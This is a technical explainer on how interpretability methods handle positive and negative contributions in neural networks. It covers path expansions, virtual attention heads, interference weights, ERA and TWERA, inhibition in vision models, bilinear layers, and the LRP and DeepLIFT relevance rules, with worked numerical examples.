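(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The first term is the direct path from a token's embedding to the logits. The next two are paths through a single head. The last contains every pair in which a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head. They note that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure in a study of what attention networks can express.

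The factors in these products are matrices, so a connection in the middle of a path has no sign of its own. The path has a sign only after the analyst multiplies the whole chain between one token's embedding and one logit's unembedding vector. The analyst therefore can't find the sign by counting negative connections, as they could for a path through single neurons.

The number of virtual heads also grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths of this kind for each choice of token positions along the way. Elhage and colleagues measured the importance of such paths without listing them. They ran a two-layer model and saved its attention weights. In a second run with those weights fixed, each head computed its output but added nothing to the stream, which left only the direct path. In a third run, each head added the output it had computed in the second,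 which restored the paths through single heads. The remaining difference from the full model came from the virtual heads, which had a small effect on prediction error. But this procedure removes all the virtual heads together, so the effect could also be small because large contributions from different virtual heads cancel.

### Two running totals

Listing every path soon becomes impractical in ordinary networks too. With ten hidden layers of 100 units each, 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ paths connect a single input to a single output. A computer evaluating a billion paths per second would need more than 3,000 years.

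The net flow needs no list, because running the network computes it. To get the gross flow, the analyst gives every unit two non-negative totals, P for the positive paths that reach it and N for the negative ones. A positive weight keeps the two totals as they are, and a negative weight exchanges them:

P_j = g_j × (positive part of b_j + sum over positive weights of w_ij × P_i + sum over negative weights of |w_ij| × N_i)

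N_j = g_j × (size of the negative part of b_j + sum over positive weights of w_ij × N_i + sum over negative weights of |w_ij| × P_i)

A positive input starts with its value in P and zero in N, and a negative input starts the other way round. The gate g_j is the one recorded in the original run, and it applies to both totals. In the worked network, the recursion gives these values:

| Unit | P | N | P − N |
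|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| y | 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |

The last row is the gross flow from the list of paths. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes attribution methods as two-player games on a network, introduces this recursion and proves that it always matches the list. The proof goes one layer at a time. If the totals are correct for one layer, they are also correct for the next, because each connection extends every path by one weight and changes the path's sign only if that weight is negative. The same rule applies to biases. For the network with 10²⁰ paths, the recursion uses each weight twice, which takes about 180,000 multiplications for one input and one output.

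An older, coarser calculation ignores both signs and gates. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) replaces every weight with its absolute value and multiplies the layers' matrices together, which adds up the sizes of all the path products. In the worked network this gives 8 + 6 + 4 = 18, which matches 12 + 6 because every gate is open. Researchers who prune attribution graphs use similar unsigned path sums.

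These totals show how much opposing flow exists but not which paths carry it. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues search for the strongest individual paths in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026). To score a path, they extend Integrated Gradients by replacing the single gradient with the product of the gradients along the path's connections, averaged over the line from baseline to input.

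Liu and colleagues' search builds paths outwards from the input. A backward pass first finds, for every unit, the largest absolute product along any path from that unit to the output. Multiplying this by the product so far gives an upper bound on the score of every path that begins with the same partial path. The search always extends the partial path with the highest bound, and once a finished path scores higher than every remaining bound, no undiscovered path can be stronger. Because the gradients change between the baseline and the input, the search computes a separate bound at each step along the line between them and adds these bounds up. On a laptop, it handled a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 units and about 10²⁸ paths. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, although this is not guaranteed for every network.

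### What net totals leave out

A net total near zero can mean that a unit's paths are all weak, or that strong ones cancel. Liu and colleagues looked for both cases in a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They chose a first-layer neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. From this neuron, 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead to that logit. The positive and negative totals over these paths nearly cancelled. Each total was about as large as in cases where the same neuron had a large net effect on another logit, so the small net contribution came from strong paths cancelling.

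Liu and colleagues then grouped the paths by the second-layer neuron they pass through. Many of these neurons also had a net contribution near zero, some because their paths were weak and others because large positive and negative paths cancelled again.

The cancellation did not depend much on the baseline. The positive and negative totals changed little whether the baseline was a black, grey, white or average image, and for most input images almost all the paths kept their signs. For a few images, nearly every sign reversed between two baselines because the neuron's activation was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other. Liu and colleagues selected this neuron because it was often active and its contribution tracked its activation poorly, so the example shows that such cancellation occurs in a trained network but not how common it is.

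They found a similar pattern between attention heads in ViT-B, the vision transformer. Paths through a head in block 1 and a head in block 5 made a small net contribution to the correct class because their positive and negative totals were similar in size. This held for all four image classes they tested, and the pattern of contributions changed sign between images of the same class. The result shows why a small combined effect is weak evidence that the individual paths are small. It does not overturn Elhage and colleagues' finding about virtual heads, which came from a small language model.

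Sometimes a circuit computes by cancellation. Liu and colleagues give the example of edge detection in the retina, where inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform and leaves a response only near edges. An analyst who discarded every unit with a net contribution of zero in a uniform region would discard the mechanism. In a network model of a mouse retina with 16 types of cell in each of two hidden layers, Liu and colleagues traced 256 paths to one output cell. The strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer cell types as the strongest excitatory ones, and became active briefly when the excitatory paths peaked. An analyst could not have located this cancellation from the net contribution of each cell type. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inhibition sharpens the output cell's response.

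### Gross flow depends on the units

How an analyst groups the paths can change the gross flow to the output but not the net flow. In the worked network, the last layer receives +8 from a and −2 from b, so looking only at that layer gives a gross flow of +8 and −2. Tracing the full paths gives +12 and −6, because the −2 from b is the sum of −6 and +4. Dividing a group of paths more finely can increase the size of the gross totals but never decrease it.

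The choice of units can inflate gross totals without limit. Suppose we replace a with two copies, both computing ReLU(2x), and let only the first feed b. We give the copies weights of 104 and −100 to y, which add up to the original 4, so the network computes the same output for every input. With x = 1, the copies now send +208 and −200 directly to y. The gross flow rises from +12 and −6 to +212 and −206, while the net flow is still +6. The size of the opposing totals therefore depends on how the network is divided into units, and two networks with identical behaviour can have very different amounts of cancellation. Replacing neurons with transcoder features also changes the units, so gross totals from the two descriptions are not directly comparable.

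The recursion also depends on conventions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) also splits the weights by sign and carries two totals, but it treats inactive units differently. If a unit has P = 1 and N = 2, its activation is zero, and the recursion with shared gates passes on 0 and 0. Zimmermann and Loho pass on 2 and 2, which also differ by zero. Their rule makes both totals convex functions of the input, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards, but it also sends flow through units that are off. They also point out that the input can be split in many ways. Starting the worked network with P = 3 and N = 2 instead of 1 and 0 still represents x = 1, but the recursion then ends with 48 and 42. Gross totals are comparable only when the analyst keeps the units, the starting split and the gate rule the same.

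### When a gate opens or closes

The expansion gives the exact output on the recorded input. It also predicts the exact result of any change that leaves every gate as it was. The ablations of a and b met this condition, because removing a only pushed b's gate further open, and removing b set b's value directly.

The frozen network can mispredict the effect of raising a. With x held at 1, it predicts that y rises by 6 for each unit added to a, 4 directly and 2 by suppressing b. This is correct up to a = 3, where b reaches zero and y is 12. At a = 4, the frozen network sets b to 3 − 4 = −1 and predicts y = 16 + 2 = 18, but the real b stays at zero and the real output is 16. Once b reaches zero, raising a further no longer changes y through the path x → a → b → y, but the frozen expansion still counts that path.

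Averaging along a line from a baseline to the input, as Liu and colleagues do, accounts for some gate changes and can give the same paths different contributions than frozen gates do. Suppose b has a bias of −0.5. At x = 1, b is then 0.5 and y is 7. With frozen gates, the three original paths still contribute +8, −6 and +4, and the bias path adds (−0.5) × (−2) = +1. As x moves from 0 to 1, b's gate opens only at the halfway point, so the averaged contributions are +8, −3 and +2. The bias gets none because it is the same at the baseline. Both sets add up to 7, but the gross flow is +13 and −6 with frozen gates and +10 and −3 with averaging.

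Even the averaged scores can differ from the result of an experiment on a single path. Liu and colleagues compared them with path patching and found that the two agree in linear networks. In a small nonlinear network that computes p + q − p × q from inputs p and q, the effect of patching one path depended on which other paths had already been patched. The averaged score equalled the Shapley value, a weighted average of the path's effect over all those possibilities, and differed from the effect of patching the path in the intact network.

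Attribution graphs for language models have the same limitation on a larger scale. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, attention and normalisation are frozen, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. They compare the resulting local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The sum also leaves out units that another unit has kept inactive. Every path through a closed gate contributes zero, even if opening that gate would change the answer.

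## Reading excitation and inhibition from the weights

A recorded gate applies only to the input it was recorded on, while the weights stay the same on every input. An analyst who could read the weights directly would therefore also understand what the network does on untested inputs. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as its assembly instructions. But an analyst can't interpret a weight of −0.3 between two units without knowing what each unit responds to and whether the two are ever active together.

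### Curves, dog heads and cars

Olah and colleagues read weights this way in InceptionV1. The car detector is the simplest case, because the signs and positions of its weights from windows and wheels together describe a car.

In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, two features are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the grid is 5 × 5, and its positive weights form a curve surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Olah and colleagues take this to mean that the later detector responds to a matching tangent at every point along its curve. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at every point, so a line that bends the wrong way lowers the later detector's activation. The whole pattern rotates with the later detector's orientation.

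Another of their circuits recognises dog heads across four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left, and a mirrored one to heads facing right. Negative weights connect the two pathways at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. A later unit receives positive weights from both and responds to a head facing either way. An analyst who read only the positive weights would find two detectors feeding a third and miss the inhibition between the first two.

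Some of these weights are products of two steps. Parts of InceptionV1 first reduce many channels to a few and then apply the larger grid, and Olah and colleagues multiplied these steps together to get a single weight between the features on either side. They note that this ignores one ReLU. Suppose a feature inhibits an intermediate unit with a weight of −2, and that unit inhibits the target with a weight of −3. The multiplied weight is +6, which looks like excitation. But if nothing else activates the intermediate unit, it is already at zero, and the feature has no effect on the target.

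Readings like these can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built curve detectors from scratch, using the main ideas of the algorithm they had read from the weights. Their hand-built neurons responded much like the trained ones to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence about the many smaller weights in the original circuit, whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

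Reading the weights between neurons also fails when neurons represent several unrelated features. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. It may therefore be more useful to read the weights between features, but the network does not store these as separate numbers.

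### Virtual weights

In a transformer, an analyst can calculate these weights. When a source feature s is active at a level a_s, it adds a_s × d_s to the residual stream, where d_s is its output vector. A later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector e_t and passes the result through its gate. Because the stream is a sum, the part of that dot product that comes from s is

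(a_s × d_s) · e_t = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The factor d_s · e_t is the virtual weight from s to t. It depends only on the two vectors, so it is the same on every input. With d_s = (2, −1, 0) and e_t = (1, 3, 1), the virtual weight is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, and a source activation of 4 contributes −4 to the target before the target's gate is applied. Normalisation rescales the stream by a positive number, which changes the size of this contribution but not its sign.

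The features of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues first add up the output vectors for every layer that the target can see:

virtual weight = (sum of s's output vectors for layers from s up to just before t) · e_t

The sign can therefore depend on how many layers separate s from the target. If s writes +1 along e_t in one layer and −2 in the next, it excites a feature that reads the stream between the two writes and inhibits one that reads it after the second, even if both features have the same input vector.

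The virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream. An attention head can also carry a feature's output from one position to another, and this route contributes a_s × (attention weight) × (d_s W_OV e_t). Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of any one head's contribution is fixed, but its size changes with the attention weight from prompt to prompt. If one head contributes positively and another negatively, their total can be positive on one prompt and negative on another. The virtual weight also leaves out influence relayed through other features.

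### Copying heads and their opposite

The same multiplication gives an attention head's direct effect on the output. The product of the embedding, the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding is a table M with a row and a column for every token. The entry in row i and column j is the amount the head adds to the logit of token j when it attends fully to token i. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues.

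An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens, v, for which vM = λv. If the eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions, which is a form of copying. If λ is negative, the head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. A common summary for a whole head is

copying score = (sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

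The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Any complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, which are the head's effects on each attended token's own logit. This sum can be positive even when some of the entries are negative. For example, suppose that attending to token A adds 4 to A's logit and −3 to B's, while attending to B adds 2 to A's logit and −1 to B's. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is the maximum of 1, even though attending to B lowers B's logit and raises A's.

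The score can also be high when the head has no effect on the prediction. In a two-token vocabulary, if attending to either token adds 1 to both logits, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the score is again 1, but the probabilities stay the same. If a head only raises "Paris" when it attends to "France", all its eigenvalues are zero, however strong the effect, because it never maps a mixture of tokens to a nonzero multiple of itself. The eigenvalues therefore help find heads that copy in general, and the entries of M show how a head changes the logit of a given word. Both describe a head that reads token embeddings and writes directly to the logits. In a deep model, the head also reads what earlier layers wrote, and later layers can alter its effect.

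### Large weights between features that never meet

Superposition causes a more serious problem for virtual weights. For example, a stream with a single dimension might carry two features, one that writes +1 when active and another that writes −1. In the next layer, each feature has a copy that should respond only to the original, so the copies read the stream with input vectors of +1 and −1. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is +1, and the weight to the other copy is −1. If only the first feature is active, the second copy receives −1, and ReLU correctly sets it to zero.

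According to the virtual weights, each feature inhibits the other's copy as strongly as it excites its own. But if the two features are never active together, this inhibition never prevents a copy from activating, because the copy it acts on would have been zero anyway. The negative weights are a by-product of representing two features in one dimension.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and present their experiments as preliminary. They trained a small network to reproduce 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through a layer with 20 dimensions, then trained a second copy from a different random start. The weights that reproduced the features were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

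In that experiment, the real weights were also mostly larger. In a harder experiment, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit to learn, the two groups overlapped, so no cutoff on size could separate them. Olah, Turner and Conerly also trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. This makes sense with ReLU, because a large negative weight into a feature that is already off leaves its output at zero.

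Interference weights still have an effect when an input activates both features. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network fail. An analyst can reasonably leave these weights out when studying how the network handles ordinary text, but may need them when looking for unusual failures.

Ameisen and colleagues saw the problem in an 18-layer language model when they ranked, by size, the virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the strongest connections were to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) add in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many virtual weights in the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each weight connects were never active together.

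### Correcting for co-activation

One remedy is to look only at features from a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. For example, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 directly raises outputs ending in 5.

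The other remedy reweights each connection by how often its two ends are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed for transcoders, is the average contribution along the connection, counted only when the target is active:

ERA from i to j = V_ij × average of (a_i when a_j > 0, otherwise 0)

Here V_ij is the virtual weight, a_i and a_j are the two activations, and the average runs over all tokens in a dataset. Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

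TWERA from i to j = V_ij × (average of a_i × a_j) / (average of a_j)

Both formulas give zero to a pair of features that are never active together. For the game-name feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible connections, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. It also gave high values to some extremely small virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together as well as on how strongly they are connected.

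Ameisen and colleagues say that TWERA handles inhibition badly, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose other inputs bring a target to 5 on 20% of tokens and leave it at zero elsewhere. A source is also active, at 2, on half of those tokens where the target is at 5. The last column gives the average change the connection causes in the target.

| Virtual weight | Target when the source is active | ERA | TWERA | Average effect |
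|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9 | +0.40 | +2.57 | +0.40 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

A connection of −2 has as large an effect as one of +2, but TWERA makes it look about a quarter as strong, because the formula weights by target activation, which inhibition lowers. At −3 the source switches the target off completely, which is the strongest effect of the three, but both corrections give it a value of zero.

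ERA and TWERA can't distinguish complete suppression from interference. They give zero to a large negative weight that completely suppresses its target, and also to a large negative weight that is useless because the two features never occur together. In both cases the two features are never active together. The cases differ in whether the target would have been active without the connection, which co-activation statistics don't measure.

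Turner and colleagues measure this directly by subtracting the connection's contribution from the target's input and passing the result through the gate again:

effect on the target = activation − gate(input before the gate − contribution)

With the connection of −3, the input before the gate is 5 − 6 = −1, so the gate outputs 0. Without the connection, the gate would output 5. The effect is therefore 0 − 5 = −5 on 10% of tokens, or −0.50 on average. A connection between features that are never active on the same token has an effect of zero. The method tests one connection at a time, so if two sources are each strong enough to suppress the target completely, removing either one leaves the target off, and both connections get a score of zero.

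### Interference weights in a small transformer

Turner and colleagues applied this correction in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They then measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness estimates how far a weight moves the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises, on average, when they remove the weight.

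One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep that token's probability small.

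Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and its largest negative weights to fragments of Latin-alphabet words. But another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of French words, has large weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these turned out to be ineffective or harmful.

A third feature depends mostly on inhibition. It responds strongly only to line breaks, usually in repetitive blocks of computer code, yet its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive and doesn't stand out from many others. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a contribution through attention almost exactly cancels their variation. Its strongest negative weights come from spaces and other whitespace. Attention to the surrounding code raises the feature's activation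 at both line breaks and whitespace, and the negative weights keep it low at whitespace. The positive token weights alone therefore don't explain why the feature responds to line breaks.

For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of token j, effectiveness takes a simple form:

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of (source activation² × p_j × (1 − p_j))

where p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. This estimate underrates strong suppression as well. Suppose two tokens would have equal probabilities, and a source active at 1 subtracts 6 from the logit of the wrong one. That token's probability falls to about 0.0025, and the formula gives 0.04 nats, the unit of error when logarithms are natural. Removing the connection would raise the error by 0.69 nats. This may explain an exception that Turner and colleagues report. They found that pruning by effectiveness worked much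 better than pruning by size for every group of weights except the negative ones from features to logits.

Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of all virtual weights while adding about 0.01 nats of error, compared with a total error of 3.38. Removing 85% added less than 0.1. Removing interference still did not make the network readable, because the remaining 30% is about 100 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% reduced the error on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter, and even in this small model some transcoder features have several meanings.

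### Positive and negative weights in vision networks

*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports that about half the weights in a typical network are negative. It argues that descriptions such as "a rabbit detector combines ears, eyes and legs" are incomplete because they ignore these weights. With ReLU, a unit at zero cannot go any lower, so a negative weight matters only on images that would otherwise have activated the unit. The activations it prevents are therefore more informative than the image that inhibits the unit most, which researchers often search for when studying inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues propose that inhibition makes features selective by preventing these activations, and they support this with experiments that remove inhibitory connections.

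Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (ICLR 2026), asked whether the two signs also carry different content. Their starting point is Dale's law in biology, which says that a neuron's outputs are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Papernotes' *Feature Segregation by Signed Weights in Artificial Vision Systems and Biological Models*, a machine-made summary of the study, gives their measure of how closely a channel follows this law:

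Dale index = max(share of positive output weights, share of negative output weights)

The index is 0.5 for an even split and 1 when all the weights have the same sign. According to the same summary, it starts near 0.5 in untrained networks and rises during training. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that ImageNet-trained networks with a higher index in the output layer were also more accurate.

That correlation is hard to interpret because classifiers that behave identically can have final weights with different signs. Suppose one channel has output weights of +1 and −1 to two classes, which gives an index of 0.5. Adding 2 to both weights makes them +3 and +1 and raises the index to 1, but it shifts both logits by the same amount for every input, so the probabilities don't change. Training may make one version more likely than another, so networks trained differently could differ in the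 index for reasons unrelated to how they recognise objects.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also ran ablations, which are more informative about content. They removed either the positive or the negative inputs to a unit and then generated images that activated it as strongly as possible. Removing the positive inputs eliminated objects and large-scale structure from the images, while removing the negative inputs left the objects and mainly changed the background textures. In the middle layers, the channels with the most consistently positive outputs responded to compact, object-like features, and those with the most consistently negative outputs responded to scattered background features. This separation was stronger in networks trained to resist adversarial examples and also appeared in networks trained without labels.

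Part of the difference follows from the design. If a unit receives only non-negative activations through negative weights, its input is highest when those activations are all zero, so nothing favors an object in the generated image. This does not explain why the negative weights carry backgrounds. The separation disappeared in networks with non-rectified activations. For tanh networks, we would expect this from the sign-flip symmetry, since under it nothing ties objects to one sign.

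Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys and fitted linear models that predicted the neurons' responses from the features of an image network. Removing the positive inputs from these models changed the preferred images more than removing the negative ones. Clearing the background around a real neuron's preferred feature increased its response, as would be expected if the background had been inhibiting the neuron.

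The sign of a connection also matters when deciding whether to keep it in a circuit. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, pruned AlexNet, an older image network, into a separate circuit for each of 1,000 categories. Pruning by a single importance ranking could remove most of the inhibition but keep the excitation it balances, so they pruned positive and negative connections separately. They also changed how they divided the pruning among layers.

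The resulting circuits used 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. They kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection belonged to 3 of the 1,000 circuits. The circuits were smaller, more accurate and more consistent than those from earlier methods, but Andrade and colleagues report only the combined result of both changes, so the gain from treating the signs separately is unclear. Earlier versions of this pruning method scored connections by activations and gradients on images, so the circuits depend on data as well as weights. The signed contributions that Melander and colleagues measured in ResNet-50 also depend on both, and neither result shows that an analyst could find the structure from the weights alone.

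### Networks with more readable weights

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to read. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who train transformers with most weights held at zero and then prune them further to isolate the circuit for one task. Fewer connections leave less room for interference. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, although the trade-off improved with scale. Similarly, training a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder removes virtual weights until each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

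Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse transformers can be compact and interpretable but unfaithful to what the model computes. A sparse circuit diagram with clear positive and negative signs therefore needs the same causal tests as any other.

Bilinear layers address the nonlinearity instead. Oramas, Sharkey and colleagues, in *Bilinear Decomposition*, identify ReLU as the main obstacle to reading a network from its weights, because the only way to find out whether a gate is open is to supply an input. A bilinear layer has no gates. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs, (w · x) × (v · x), so every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

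y = sum over i and j of B_ij × x_i × x_j

The numbers B_ij come from the weights alone and hold for every input. We can always arrange them symmetrically, with B_ij = B_ji, and the output then splits into separate patterns:

y = sum over k of λ_k × (u_k · x)²

The u_k are input directions at right angles to one another. A square is never negative, so a direction with a positive λ_k can only raise the output and one with a negative λ_k can only lower it, whatever the input. For example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², so x₁ can only raise the output and x₂ can only lower it.

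In a bilinear layer, the sign belongs to a pattern of inputs and not always to a single input. In the layer y = x₁ × x₂, increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. The output can be split into two squared patterns: the square of x₁ + x₂ raises it, and the square of x₁ − x₂ lowers it. Stacking a second bilinear layer on the first produces products of up to four inputs, so this split into squares no longer covers the whole network.

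## Backward rules that separate positive from negative relevance

Few networks in use are bilinear. In a ReLU network or a transformer, an analyst who wants signed contributions usually has to run the model on an input first. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, then works backwards from the output. It takes the value of one logit as its relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the pixels or tokens.

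At each step the shares add up to the amount being divided, a property called conservation, so the total relevance that reaches the input equals the logit. Conservation does not determine how much of the relevance is positive and how much is negative, since a logit of 6 can be split as 10 − 4, 30 − 24 or 6 + 0. The variants of LRP differ mainly in the relevance they assign to inhibitory inputs.

### Dividing the relevance of one unit

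Let z_ij be the activation of input i times its weight to unit j, and let R_j be the relevance of unit j. The basic rule divides R_j in proportion to these signed terms:

relevance of i = sum over j of (z_ij / sum over k of z_kj) × R_j

The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative terms separately:

relevance of i = sum over j of (α × share of i in the positive terms − β × share of i in the negative terms) × R_j, with α − β = 1

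The shares within each group add up to 1, so if a unit has inputs of both kinds, the total it passes on is (α − β) × R_j = R_j. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, in which only the positive terms receive relevance.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives +10 from an excitatory input and −4 from an inhibitory one, so its activation is also 6.

| Rule | Excitatory input | Inhibitory input |
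|---|---|---|
| Basic | +10 | −4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | +12 | −6 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | +30 | −24 |
| z+ | +6 | 0 |

The basic rule assigns the inhibitory input exactly what it subtracted, while the alpha-beta rule assigns it −β × 6, however strong the inhibition was. If the inhibitory input had contributed only −0.1, the unit's activation would be 9.9. If its relevance were also 9.9, the basic rule would assign that input −0.1, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 would assign it −9.9. The alpha-beta value still has the right sign, but its size is a poor measure of how much the input inhibited the unit.

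Another variant, the gamma rule, multiplies the positive terms by 1 + γ before dividing. With γ = 1, the terms above become 20 and −4, and the inputs receive relevance of +7.5 and −1.5. As γ grows, the result approaches that of the z+ rule.

The differences matter more over several layers. In the small network with three paths, a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(3x − a) and y = 4a − 2b, with x = 1 and y = 6. If a unit with only one kind of input passes all its relevance to that kind, the rules give these values:

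| Rule | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Relevance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +12 | −2 | +6 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | +18 | −6 | +6 |
| z+ | +6 | 0 | +6 |

All three rules assign the input a relevance of 6, so we can't use conservation to determine which is right about a and b. We can use ablation instead. Setting a to zero lowers y by 12, and setting b to zero raises it by 2. The basic rule matches both effects because b's relevance of −2 becomes positive when it passes to a through a negative weight. The z+ rule assigns b no relevance, so it also leaves out the part of a's effect that comes from suppressing b.

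In ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to the gradient times the input, according to earlier work cited in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020). It therefore has the same problems as the gradient, including the noisy maps that led researchers to try other rules.

### Credit when two inputs cancel

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it explains the difference between an activation and its value on a reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the contributions to add up to the target's change from its reference value. At a nonlinearity, their Rescale rule multiplies the contributions by the ratio

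change in output / change in input

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that for ReLU networks without biases, and with a reference of zero, this gives the same result as the basic LRP rule and gradient times input.

The methods treat biases differently. The unit ReLU(x − 10) outputs 1 when x = 11. Gradient times input assigns 11 to x and −10 to the bias, although both would get zero if x were just below 10. DeepLIFT assigns 1 to x and never assigns anything to a bias, so the contribution of x rises from zero without a jump as x passes 10.

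The Rescale rule still treats a unit's positive and negative inputs alike, which causes trouble when they cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 10 and 6, it computes

min(10, 6) = 10 − ReLU(10 − 6) = 10 − 4 = 6

The ReLU is active, so raising the 10 slightly raises both the direct term and the ReLU's output, and the two changes cancel. The 10 therefore has a gradient of 0, and its gradient times input is also 0. Raising the 6 lowers the ReLU's output and raises the final output by the same amount, so the 6 has a gradient of 1 and a credit of 6.

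With a reference of zero for both inputs, DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative changes separately:

1. The ReLU's input has changed by +10 from one source and −6 from the other.
2. Adding the +10 alone raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 10. Adding it after the −6 raises the output from 0 to 4. The average effect is +7.
3. Adding the −6 alone leaves the output at 0. Adding it after the +10 lowers the output from 10 to 4. The average effect is −3.
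4. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from the input of 10. That input therefore gets 10 − 7 = 3, and the input of 6 gets −(−3) = 3.

The credits of 0 and 6 show which input would move the output if it rose slightly. The credits of 3 and 3 show how much of the rise from 0 to 6 each input should get, averaged over the order in which the inputs arrive. In this network, they match the Shapley–Shubik division. Neither pair gives the ablation effects, because setting either input to zero lowers the minimum to zero, a change of −6. The credit of 0 therefore does not mean that the input of 10 was unnecessary.

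In a larger network, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values, because at each nonlinearity it averages over the two orders of adding the positive and negative groups, not over all orderings of the network's inputs. It can also assign credit inside a unit that is off. If a ReLU receives +3 and −5, its output is zero and the Rescale rule gives both inputs zero, but RevealCancel gives them +1.5 and −1.5. These values are useful if the −5 is a real signal that kept the unit off. If both inputs are noise, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, zeros are preferable.

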